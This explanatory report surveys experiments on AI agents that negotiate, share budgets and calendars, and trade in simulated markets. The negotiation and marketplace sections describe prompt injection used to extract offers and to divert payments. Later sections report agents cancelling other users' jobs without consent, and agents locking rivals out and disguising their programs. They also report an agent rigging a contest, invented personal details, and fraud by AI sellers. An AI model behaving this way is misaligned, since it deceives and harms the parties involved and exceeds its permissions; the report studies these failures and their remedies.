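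The participants also had less chance to show any skill. They described their wishes in a short chat, and could not rewrite the instructions or watch their agents practise. Anthropic tested only whether aggression helped, whereas in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition aggression had mixed results and preparation worked best. A stronger model may also prepare without being told to, so good instructions would add less, though neither study tested this.

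Anthropic's later experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), was a more sensitive test. Employees from six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for another book. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions. Agents told to be tough and unsparing still did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting.

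Agents in Project Swap lost more by not knowing their principals' tastes than by trading poorly. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, compared with 22 or 23 for a coin toss. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after five minutes, but at that accuracy many swaps could still disappoint. The most useful skill for most people is therefore probably explaining what they want. The importer would gain more by telling its agent which safety certificates the lamps need than by telling it to bargain hard.

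### When a strong agent enlarges the gains

Giving one side a better agent does not have to harm the other. Suppose that in the lamp negotiation, where any price from $8 to $12 suits both sides, delivery two weeks early is worth another $1 a lamp to the importer and costs the factory 30 cents.

| Deal | Importer's surplus | Factory's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, normal delivery | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
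| $9.50, normal delivery | $2.50 | $1.50 | $4.00 |
| $10.60, early delivery | $2.40 | $2.30 | $4.70 |
| $9.60, early delivery | $3.40 | $1.30 | $4.70 |

An agent that pushes the price down to $9.50 just moves 50 cents from the factory to the buyer. An agent that discovers how much early delivery is worth can add 70 cents to the total, and at $10.60 both sides are better off than under the original deal. But the same agent might push the price down to $9.60, which leaves the factory worse off than before. The larger total protects the factory only if the factory can refuse and get a better deal elsewhere.

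In *Choose Your Agent*, by Zhu et al. (a different group from the one that compared nine models), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. The game gave them many chances to find exchanges that helped both sides. Each player had coloured chips and a private value for each colour. On each of the game's nine turns, one player proposed an exchange, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

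Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. The advisor suggested a move, the coach commented on the player's own idea, and the delegate acted for the player. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles, and on any turn players could choose not to use it.

Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total surplus. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in all three games, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored the proposals and went back to the kinds of trade people usually make. Zhu et al. call this a human filter.

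The delegates also raised surplus by 21.6% for players who made their own decisions. An agent could gain only by proposing an exchange that another player would accept, so the other player shared the benefit of any good exchange the agent found. Because communication was limited, agents had few ways to pressure anyone or extract a secret.

The estimate for unassisted players is less certain than the one for whole groups, because Zhu et al. randomised the order in which groups had access to each kind of help but let players decide when to use it. They also warn that the results may not apply to games with other payoffs or more communication.

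Despite these gains, only 19% of the participants liked the delegate best, while 44% preferred the advisor. This preference may have been reasonable, since players could not easily tell that the delegate's trades were better than their own, and there was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the person who delegated. Zhu et al. propose a compromise in which the agent acts unless its principal vetoes the move within a set time. This would preserve some control, but it would bring back the human filter if people vetoed unfamiliar trades too often.

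In the simulated sales of cars and homes, by contrast, the agents bargained only over price, so a better agent could add to the total only by closing a deal that would otherwise have failed.

Project Deal falls in between. When Opus agents got better prices, the people they traded with lost the same amount. The two extra deals per person may have been new trades, or deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 came from the real one, in which everyone had Opus, while the other three averaged 199. This comparison is rough, because one of those three also used only Opus, but it gives no sign that better agents increased total trade.

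### What an agent owes the other side

The instructions that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used prompt injection, which means planting commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. This would not work on a person. The agent used it to make opponents reveal what they might offer. When they later proposed something worse, it asked how it was supposed to accept that, a standard move from a well-known negotiation method. Opposing agents' ratings of the experience were among the lowest 4% in the competition.

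This is different from driving a hard bargain. Unlike an agent that gives in to a good argument, one that obeys commands in the importer's messages is in effect not representing the factory at all. 凤凰网 reports that Vaccaro has since run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and that in one of them an agent tried prompt injection to obtain private information.

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to know how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still considering whether the outcome is fair. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as being loyal to a client without disregarding the other party.

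Anthropic wrote in its account of Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests.

The American Bar Association's model rules make a similar distinction for lawyers, who must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side but may keep quiet about the lowest offer a client would accept. By that standard, the importer's agent could conceal that it would pay $12, but could not invent an offer of $8.50 from another factory.

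AI agents can break such a rule without planning to deceive. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog mentioned that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. The remark did no harm, but an invented detail about the condition of a used car could cost the buyer thousands of dollars.

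Agents can also be too considerate of the other side. Some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book. Colleagues at a book exchange may approve of that, but the importer would probably object if its agent paid an extra dollar a lamp because the factory seemed to need the money. An agent should therefore be generous only with its principal's permission, but it should be honest whatever its principal wants.

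A written mandate could settle part of this in advance. According to a person close to Anthropic, the company has explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make agents wary of their opponents without making them paranoid. Such a mandate would help the importer show that its agent had exceeded its authority, but it would help the factory only if the factory could see the relevant terms.

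A better model keeps its advantage even when agents are honest and have a mandate. The Opus agents in Project Deal got better prices without any reported trickery, and the people who lost money to them considered the deals fair. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers who compared the nine models, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, and that this might require government action. A shopper who knew that a store's agent ran on a much stronger model could compare prices elsewhere before letting their own agent agree to anything.

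## Experiments: agents of different people sharing one resource

Unlike agents that bargain, agents that book from the same calendar or spend from the same budget may not know about one another, and may get in one another's way without ever negotiating. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues tested whether people who share a resource in this way do better with an agent each or with a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests.

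The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In a team of separate agents, each agent started with only its own user's request. Each request was easy enough for one agent to handle, but there was never enough of the shared resource to satisfy everyone. The researchers ran these teams with and without a way to send messages, and usually repeated each scenario at least 20 times. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with messages allowed.

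| Setting | What counts as success | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible plan | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Group food orders and trip bookings | The order respects one user's special request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |
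| Queue for code changes before a deadline | Value of changes accepted, compared with the best possible plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |

On the computing budget, the coordinator beat the separate agents in all 22 usable scenarios with Opus 5 and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios with each of the other four models, so its lead does not depend on a few odd scenarios. The researchers chose how much each job was worth, but other values that kept the same order of priority gave almost the same counts. The clinic comparison may slightly favour coordinators, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle.

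### How a shared budget goes to waste

In one scenario, four researchers shared a budget of 100 million tokens for the night, but their jobs needed 288 million. One researcher needed her results for a launch review on Monday, and another said Friday would be fine. All the jobs started automatically. At their planned pace, they would use up the budget in about five hours but needed fifteen hours to finish, so an agent that left them all running would waste nearly all of the budget. A better plan was to finish the launch jobs using 72 million tokens and half of a third researcher's jobs using 27 million, and to stop the rest early.

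Without messages, separate agents achieved 7% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop. The inactivity looks like free riding, although these agents saved no effort by staying idle. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

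The system let anyone cancel any job, and some agents cancelled other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with such cancellations usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, but that does not help the users whose jobs were cancelled. A firm would probably stop using a shared system if a competitor's agent could cancel its jobs.

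### Different settings needed different remedies

For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. This raised the result by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model and team size, even when the lead could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But the lead was also told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone," so clearer instructions might have helped the coordinator too.

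A lead without clear instructions can make things worse. In the hardest code scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes on a single test machine, and only 105 minutes remained.

| Arrangement in the hardest code scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
| Separate agents and a lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Separate agents that know the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
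| The same, with an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| A lead that knows the order and drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |

The last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so the exact ranking among them is uncertain. The coordinator did not know the official order either, and had to work out which changes mattered. The main thing the separate agents lacked was a decision about who should give way, which a person could supply in one sentence.

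A fixed order also helps when agents need several resources at once. Suppose the importer's agent has reserved a production slot and is waiting for space on a ship, while a competitor's agent has reserved the space and is waiting for the slot. Neither gives up its reservation, so neither gets its lamps, a situation engineers call deadlock. *DPBench* (2026), a test by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, found that one round of messages did not reliably prevent it. Groups of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash still deadlocked in 87% of runs. An instruction to claim resources in a set order reduced the rate to zero. If every agent must reserve the slot before the ship space, an agent that holds the space already has its slot, so two agents cannot each be waiting for what the other holds.

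In the clinic, part of the problem was that information arrived in pieces. One patient on the blood thinner warfarin called to postpone a blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter called another agent about her inhaler and mentioned that he had started an antibiotic. Together, the two calls meant that he needed the test that day. When facts were scattered across calls, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the separate agents succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%.

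But agents often had the facts and still did not act. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient with scattered facts, one agent eventually knew everything relevant. These agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, even though the clinic's rules allowed the move. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5 when stricter booking instructions told agents not to put off an urgent patient, to act on what relatives said and to book before ending the call. Both results are above the coordinator's, but the coordinator never received these instructions.

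Agents sometimes did better with less communication. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of clinic cases when they could not message one another, and in 70% when they could. Even without messaging, they could share important information through the notes they left in patients' records.

For group orders, the main difficulty was timing. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease asked his colleagues not to spend their $92 budget on a special meal for him, because two gluten-free side dishes would do. Across all such scenarios, in at least 94% of completed orders, someone had sent the user's request to the agent placing the order. But the agent had received the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of completed orders, because messages waited until the agent finished what it was doing. Agents that received the request in time were much more likely to respect it.

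The remedy was a check that refused an agent's order until the agent had read its messages. The researchers tested it on runs that had failed. Repeating those runs without changes fixed 45.5% of them with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, so chance accounts for a good deal of the improvement. With the check, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded. Giving a lead agent sole control of the order did no better than repeating the runs.

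House rules that told agents to leave other people's items alone had a weaker effect, raising success in new runs from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. Even with these rules, over 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent. A freight site that wants customers' agents to read a notice about a port strike should therefore block bookings until they have opened it, rather than just ask them to read it.

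### Why rivals seldom have a coordinator

Colleagues who share a budget can appoint one agent to manage it. If two competing importers shared an agent, they would have to tell it what each shipment is worth to them and how long it can wait, which is the information they most want to hide from each other. *WeClawArena*, a test environment for agents with different owners, assumes that no owner can directly see another's files, records or policies.

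The importers would also have to agree on whom the coordinator serves. Suppose both want the last space on a ship, which is worth $3,000 to one and $5,000 to the other. If their own agents race for it and each wins half the time, the expected gains are $1,500 and $2,500. A coordinator that maximises total value gives the space to the second importer every time, which raises the total from $4,000 to $5,000 but leaves the first importer with nothing. The lead agent in the budget tests had instructions of this kind, which described a zero allocation as "a normal, defensible outcome." The first importer has no reason to accept such a coordinator unless the second pays it for the space. If the second pays $2,000, the importers gain $2,000 and $3,000, more than either would expect from the race.

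The tests also relied on users being honest. One researcher, for example, volunteered that her work could wait until Friday. A rival that knows urgent orders go first has an incentive to call its own order urgent, and a coordinator that believes everyone can no longer tell which orders are urgent. When users are rivals, a site can more easily enforce a rule that needs no private information, such as a booking fee or a limit on requests per customer.

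### Crowding the same queue

A limit on requests would have helped in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where one group of agents sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted, about 20,500 per job. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have handled, so the figures measure the congestion better than the work lost to it. Anthropic proposes a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects its success to depend on the model and the agents' goals.

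*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) traces such overloads to agents that reason alike. Suppose 100 agents want to use a site with room for 50, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to go now. On average 50 turn up, with a standard deviation of 5, so the number rarely passes 60. If the agents instead study the same records and reach similar conclusions, their choices become correlated, and a correlation of 0.3 between any two agents raises the standard deviation to about 28. The site is then sometimes badly overloaded and sometimes half empty, even though average demand is the same. An importer might get through faster if its agent waited a random time before trying.

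Reasoning alike can also help when agents must agree on who goes first. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) examined 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over goals that more than one agent wanted. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on how to resolve more than 90% of the conflicts at the first attempt, without negotiating. Gemma 4 12B, a small model, reached 99%. But the agents were working toward a common result, so no principal lost anything when an agent gave way.

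A shared resource can also run down slowly. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four copies of a model draw electricity from one renewable reserve. Each has the goal of keeping its own supply going, and none is instructed to protect the reserve. The paper studies a failure in which no single withdrawal does much harm, but together the withdrawals leave less electricity for everyone later.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

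Anthropic told three agents to translate one program into different languages. Each agent had its own machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could control. Taking turns was not a solution here, and over four hours the agents locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own.

Anthropic counted a run as ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, and only two or three had any other outcome. Runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

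The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Truces often included an apology, a clean-up and a request for a person to step in.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After it won, the other two gave up the tasks their users had set. That result may be tolerable inside one firm, where a manager can overrule it. Between rivals, an agent that gave up the importer's production slot after losing a contest designed by a competitor's agent would have failed its principal, even if the dispute ended peacefully. There might also be nobody with authority over both sides who could step in.

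ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer security agency, recommends isolating agents from one another, giving them only the permissions they need and reviewing their logs. Limiting permissions addresses the underlying problem in this experiment, since an agent can lock out its rivals only if it has the right to manage their accounts.

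### Whether stronger models cooperate better

The truces of Mythos 5 support the idea that cooperation improves with ability. The shared-budget experiment also supports it, but the improvement is much smaller when separate agents are measured against a coordinator using the same model. They achieved 38% of the coordinator's result with Sonnet 5 and 47% with Opus 5. In absolute terms, the separate agents' result more than doubled, but the coordinator's also doubled, from 32% to 64%, and a coordinator has nobody to cooperate with.

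The clinic experiment showed the opposite pattern. When patients gave all the facts in one call, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 71% of cases, Sonnet 5 agents in 85% and GPT-5.6-terra agents in 90%. Three-quarters of the patients whom Opus 5 failed in this condition got an appointment on a later day. Opus 5 was also the model that never cancelled another user's job without consent. A reluctance to disturb other people's arrangements could have prevented such cancellations and also lowered its success rate in the clinic, though nobody tested this.

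Anthropic concluded that the ability to make peace is separate from other abilities, because its Mythos models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict. A more capable agent can act forcefully sooner. The agents in all of these conflicts also ran on copies of one model. An importer with a strong model will often share a freight site with firms that use weaker ones, and a truce between copies of the same model is poor evidence of how the importer's agent would treat the other firms' agents.

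Training may matter more than general ability. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a lead agent helped make them defer to one another. That deference contributed to a real attack on the company Hugging Face, which some agents justified by pointing out that their peers were doing it. Training agents against exploitative opponents could have the opposite effect and make them keep pursuing their goals when they should stop. The importer wants an agent that won't give up its production slot just because someone asks, but also won't sabotage a competitor to keep it. Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to train for both.

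## Simulated markets: agents competing for customers and contracts

The option to buy elsewhere is a customer's main protection against a bad deal. When an agent shops for the customer, this protection depends on whether the agent compares offers and on how sellers respond. Researchers have studied both in simulated markets where AI agents buy, sell or look for work.

### How a buyer's agent picks a seller

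*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, gave an agent to each of 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and home-improvement contractors in another. A customer's agent searched a directory of names and short descriptions, then wrote to businesses to ask about prices and extras such as parking. A business's agent could answer and propose an order but could not contact customers first. The customer's agent completed the purchase by paying for a proposed order.

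Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The researchers valued a complete order at twice the average price of its items, and an incomplete one at nothing. If the items cost $15 on average, a complete order is worth $30, so a customer gains $16 from a restaurant that provides everything for $14 and loses $12 at one that charges $12 but lacks the parking they wanted. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses, and does not include the businesses' profits.

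In the restaurant market, the highest possible welfare was about $2,200. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post about the same experiments, reports that agents running on GPT-5 reached about $2,000 and those on GPT-4.1 about $1,850 when a search returned three businesses. The leading models also did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they asked about the extras.

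When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' welfare fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to low reasoning) and by 4% with GPT-4o. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' welfare still fell from about $1,700 to $1,350. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses gets more poor offers early on and then accepts one.

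The agents usually bought from the first business to reply. When three businesses made offers, GPT-4o agents always chose the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents did so 93% of the time and Gemini agents 87%. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, but in the contractor market it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. A rate of 7% would then be a single purchase, so the 10- to 30-fold estimate is imprecise.

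Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, and the test did not measure how much better a later offer would have to be for an agent to choose it. But the preference for the first offer has persisted beyond the models of 2025. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge after adding a marketing cue to its listing, found that AI shoppers strongly prefer the first option. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model has shown that it is not simply taking the first offer.

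Such agents reward a business for replying fast more than for improving its offer. If one factory's agent offers the importer lamps at $10 within a second, and another factory's agent takes a minute to work out a price of $9, the first factory probably gets the order. The second factory then has more reason to buy a faster system than to make cheaper lamps. A factory whose sales staff reply the next morning has almost no chance. A trading platform could end this race to reply first by holding all offers until a deadline, or the importer could tell its agent to wait for five offers. Bansal and colleagues did not test either remedy.

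The experiments also tested whether businesses could gain by cheating. Some restaurants' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews or false warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others contained commands addressed to the customer's agent, the same prompt injection technique that one contestant used in the negotiation competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents were almost unaffected. Gemini agents resisted everything except the most aggressive commands, which announced an emergency and claimed that competing restaurants had been closed. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted commands diverted every payment to the restaurant that used them. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

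The reward for cheating therefore depends on which models the customers use. A restaurant may not know which models those are, but inventing an award costs nothing, so it can be profitable even if only a few customers have a weak agent. Honest restaurants lose those customers however good their food is, so someone has to check the claims and punish restaurants that make false ones.

### Agents that bid for work

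*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform where agents compete on price as well as reputation, unlike the restaurants in the previous market, which never changed their prices. In each round, the platform lists jobs with their budgets. Every agent then either bids, by ranking the jobs it wants and naming a price for each, or gives up that round's income to improve one skill by training.

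Nobody can see how skilled an agent is. Instead, the platform publishes a reputation between 0 and 1 for each agent in each type of work, based on its past results. Recent results count for more than old ones, and a newcomer starts with roughly the average reputation for that type of work. In the standard version, the platform scores each bid by

score = q^0.6 / x^0.4,

where q is the agent's reputation and x is its price as a share of the budget. The platform also adds some random variation, because real clients differ in taste. Suppose a job has a budget of $100 and an agent with a reputation of 0.8 asks for all of it. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 gets the same score only if it asks for about $65. A good reputation is therefore worth money, and an agent without one has to work cheaply to earn it.

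When the platform revealed the winning prices from the previous round, agents undercut them, which reduced pay. Late in the simulation, the average winning bid was 61% of the job's budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. Agents also tended to train less when they competed so closely on price. Winning bids fell under every variation of the rules that Chiu and colleagues tried, though in other markets published prices can help sellers keep prices up.

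An agent on a flat fee received its full bid regardless of the quality of its work. With performance pay, the platform multiplied the bid by the quality of the work, so an agent that bid $70 and delivered a quality of 0.8 received $56. This gave agents more reason to improve than a flat fee did. Performance pay raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. It also increased training on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked.

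Work can become concentrated because an AI agent, unlike a person, can do many jobs at once, so the agent with the best reputation can take every job it is likely to win. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration among 100 agents with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of job, because agents could then build reputations in separate niches. The agents acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market rather than from strategy.

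Work was more evenly spread when eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, won 15.0% of the work, GPT-5 won 14.2% and Llama 4 Maverick won only 3.7%. But each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, so none could win more than about 19%. A platform that uses such a cap to limit concentration also has to stop firms from getting around it by registering many copies of the same agent.

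GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 earned almost the same over 100 rounds, $727 and $703, but bid differently. GPT-OSS-120B bid 55% of the budget on the jobs it won and had a win rate of 93%, while GPT-5 bid 74% and had a win rate of 59%. Instructions also mattered. In markets where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents told to assess their own competitiveness, study their rivals and plan ahead won 14.3% of the work, compared with 9% to 10% for agents with standard instructions. Instructions to prepare also worked well in the negotiation competition.

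Chiu and colleagues call their simulation "a stylized testbed, not a predictive model of real labor markets." It leaves out employment law, disputes over finished work, the cost of computing and any agreements between agents. The finding that agents undercut prices they can see is more likely to carry over to a real platform than the size of the pay cut.

### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

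Clients on the freelance platform could at least judge the finished work, but sometimes a buyer cannot. Suppose the importer's lamps fail a safety test. A specialist can tell whether they need a new cable or a redesigned circuit, but the importer has to take the specialist's word for it. Economists call such services credence goods, and medical treatment and car repairs are common examples.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for such services with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a minor or a major problem with equal probability, and only the sellers know which. A minor repair costs the seller 2 and solves only minor problems. A major repair costs 6 and solves either kind. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. A seller can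 cheat by doing too little, by doing too much, or by charging for a major repair after doing a minor one.

If no rules apply, a selfish seller always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. A buyer who expects this will get 10 half of the time, or 5 on average, and so should pay no more than 3.4. If buyers can verify which repair the seller did, though not whether they needed it, a seller that charges 3 for a minor repair and 7 for a major one earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. At those prices, a buyer pays 5 on average, is certain to have the problem solved, and gains 5. Buyers should therefore look for equal profit margins as well as low prices.

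The buyers' agents did not do this. They responded mainly to how low the prices were. In one-round markets with no rules, they almost always stayed out unless the sellers were instructed to maximise the combined payoff. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers joined. The table compares these longer markets with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played nearly the same game. There were no rules against cheating, and buyers could not recognise a seller from one round to the next.

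| Outcome | People | AI sellers with no stated goal | AI sellers told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 4.37 |
| Buyers per seller that had any | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Sellers' rate of doing too little for a major problem | 73% | Nearly 100% | 2% |
| Sellers' rate of overcharging | 79% | 62% | 4% |
| Average gain per buyer each round | 1.21 | 1.61 | 5.55 |
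| Average gain per seller each round | 2.36 | 2.04 | −0.01 |

Prices were lower and sales much more concentrated in the AI markets than in the human ones. If four buyers picked among four sellers at random, each seller with any customers would have about 1.5 on average, which is close to the figure for people. The AI buyers instead crowded to the same seller, probably because all four judged the same prices in the same way. One seller may not have dominated for long, because a different seller could be the cheapest in the next round.

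Fraud among the AI sellers depended almost entirely on a sentence in their instructions, whereas people cheated often but not always. AI sellers with no stated goal, or told to maximise their own payoff, almost always did too little to fix a major problem, while those told to be fair rarely did.

The AI buyers' gain of 1.61 may be inflated, because minor problems probably came up more often than the design intended. If half of the problems were major, buyers who paid 4.66 and seldom got a major problem solved should have averaged only about 0.6 a round. The evidence that buyers gain is stronger when sellers were told to be fair. Those sellers solved nearly every problem but made no profit, so a firm would have little reason to give its agent that instruction.

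Fair sellers did better when buyers could verify the repair, earning 0.85 a round, compared with 0.69 for sellers with no stated goal. But all the sellers in each market had the same instruction, so the result does not show that one honest seller could survive among cheats.

Rules that help people did not reliably help the agents. Verification reduced the rate at which human sellers did too little from 73% to 53%, but the rate stayed at 100% for AI sellers with no stated goal. A legal duty to solve the problem worked better, and every buyer took part under it even in one-round markets, although some sellers still overcharged. So the importer would be safer with a contract that makes the specialist liable for the result than with one that only lets its agent inspect the work.

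### Whether bystanders pay for other people's assistants

A common way to profit from inattentive customers is to advertise a low price and add fees that they could avoid but usually don't. Suppose it costs a car rental firm $80 to rent out a car for a day. The firm charges $70, and an optional extra that most customers forget to cancel brings in $10 on average. If half of the customers get an AI assistant that always cancels the extra, the firm's average fee income drops to $5, and it has to raise its daily rate to $75 to break even. Every customer then pays $5 more for the car, but only those with an assistant save the $10 in fees.

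The cross-subsidy argument is that customers who pay the fee keep the advertised price low for those who avoid it, so as more people use assistants to avoid it, everyone else pays more. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this argument in a simulated rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models.

The contract in their market had two avoidable fees. One, of up to $15, applied if the renter returned the car without refuelling it, a task no software can do for a person. The other, of up to $12, was for an extra and applied unless the renter cancelled it online before a deadline. Half of the renters received an assistant that could cancel the extra with their approval. The bystanders were the tenth of renters who never had an assistant. A renter who failed to get a car paid $120 for taxis.

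Huang and Xiao ran each market for eight periods without assistants and then copied it. In some copies the sellers were frozen and kept their old prices and fees. In others they were adaptive and could change their fees and daily rates, move the fees to a less visible place or make cancellation harder. Copies without assistants served as a comparison. All the copies had the same renters, days and random events, so the difference between the frozen and adaptive copies comes from the sellers' response.

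With frozen sellers, renters who had assistants spent $13.7 a day less. Adaptation by sellers cut that saving by about a third, to $8.7. Huang and Xiao had also made a forecast by replacing the language models with simple rules based on the renters' and assistants' measured behaviour. The table compares that forecast with the average over thirty markets and its 95% margin of error.

| Change once sellers had adapted | Forecast | Thirty simulated markets |
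|---|---|---|
| Daily saving for renters with an assistant | $5.6 | $8.7 ± 1.4 |
| Rise in the daily rental rate | $9.6 | $4.4 ± 1.8 |
| Extra daily cost for bystanders | $3.6 | $0.4 ± 0.9 |

The extra cost for bystanders cannot be distinguished from zero. It could still be about a dollar a day, but the forecast of $3.6 is well outside the margin of error. In the first ten markets alone, the extra cost was $1.7, just above the margin of error of $1.6. The next twenty showed a saving of $0.3. Huang and Xiao had decided to combine the two groups before they ran the second.

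Bystanders avoided most of the predicted cost because sellers that dropped a fee dropped it for everyone. As assistants cancelled the extra, sellers lowered both fees and in about a fifth of cases charged none. The share of rentals in which bystanders paid for the extra fell by 30 percentage points. At the maximum fee of $12, that would save them $3.60 per rental on average, offsetting most of the $4.40 increase in the daily rate.

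### Why the sellers' choices decided the result

The forecast assumed that sellers would follow their pricing tool exactly, and it overestimated how much they would raise the daily rate. The language-model sellers took the tool's advice on fees only about a quarter of the time. Huang and Xiao then switched the sellers to a different language model but kept the renters and assistants the same. The new sellers followed the tool closely and charged no fees in 87% of cases, compared with 19% for the original sellers.

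In another test, the original sellers were told that the pricing tool would set the fees. The sellers proposed the tool's fees themselves in 99% of cases, and the share of cases with no fee rose from 19% to 89%. The saving from having an assistant fell from $10.4 to $5.1 a day, because there were fewer fees left to avoid. Bystanders seemed to do slightly better, but six markets were too few to be sure.

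The results from seven versions of the market fit a pattern in which bystanders lose more when sellers depend more on fees, but only two were certain enough to tell a cost from a saving. In one, where bystanders had been paying $12.7 a day in fees and the sellers followed fixed rules, assistants cost them another $3.6. In the other, where a second family of models played every role and fees were already low, bystanders saved $4.7. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but the same kind of assistant can clearly have different effects on bystanders in different markets.

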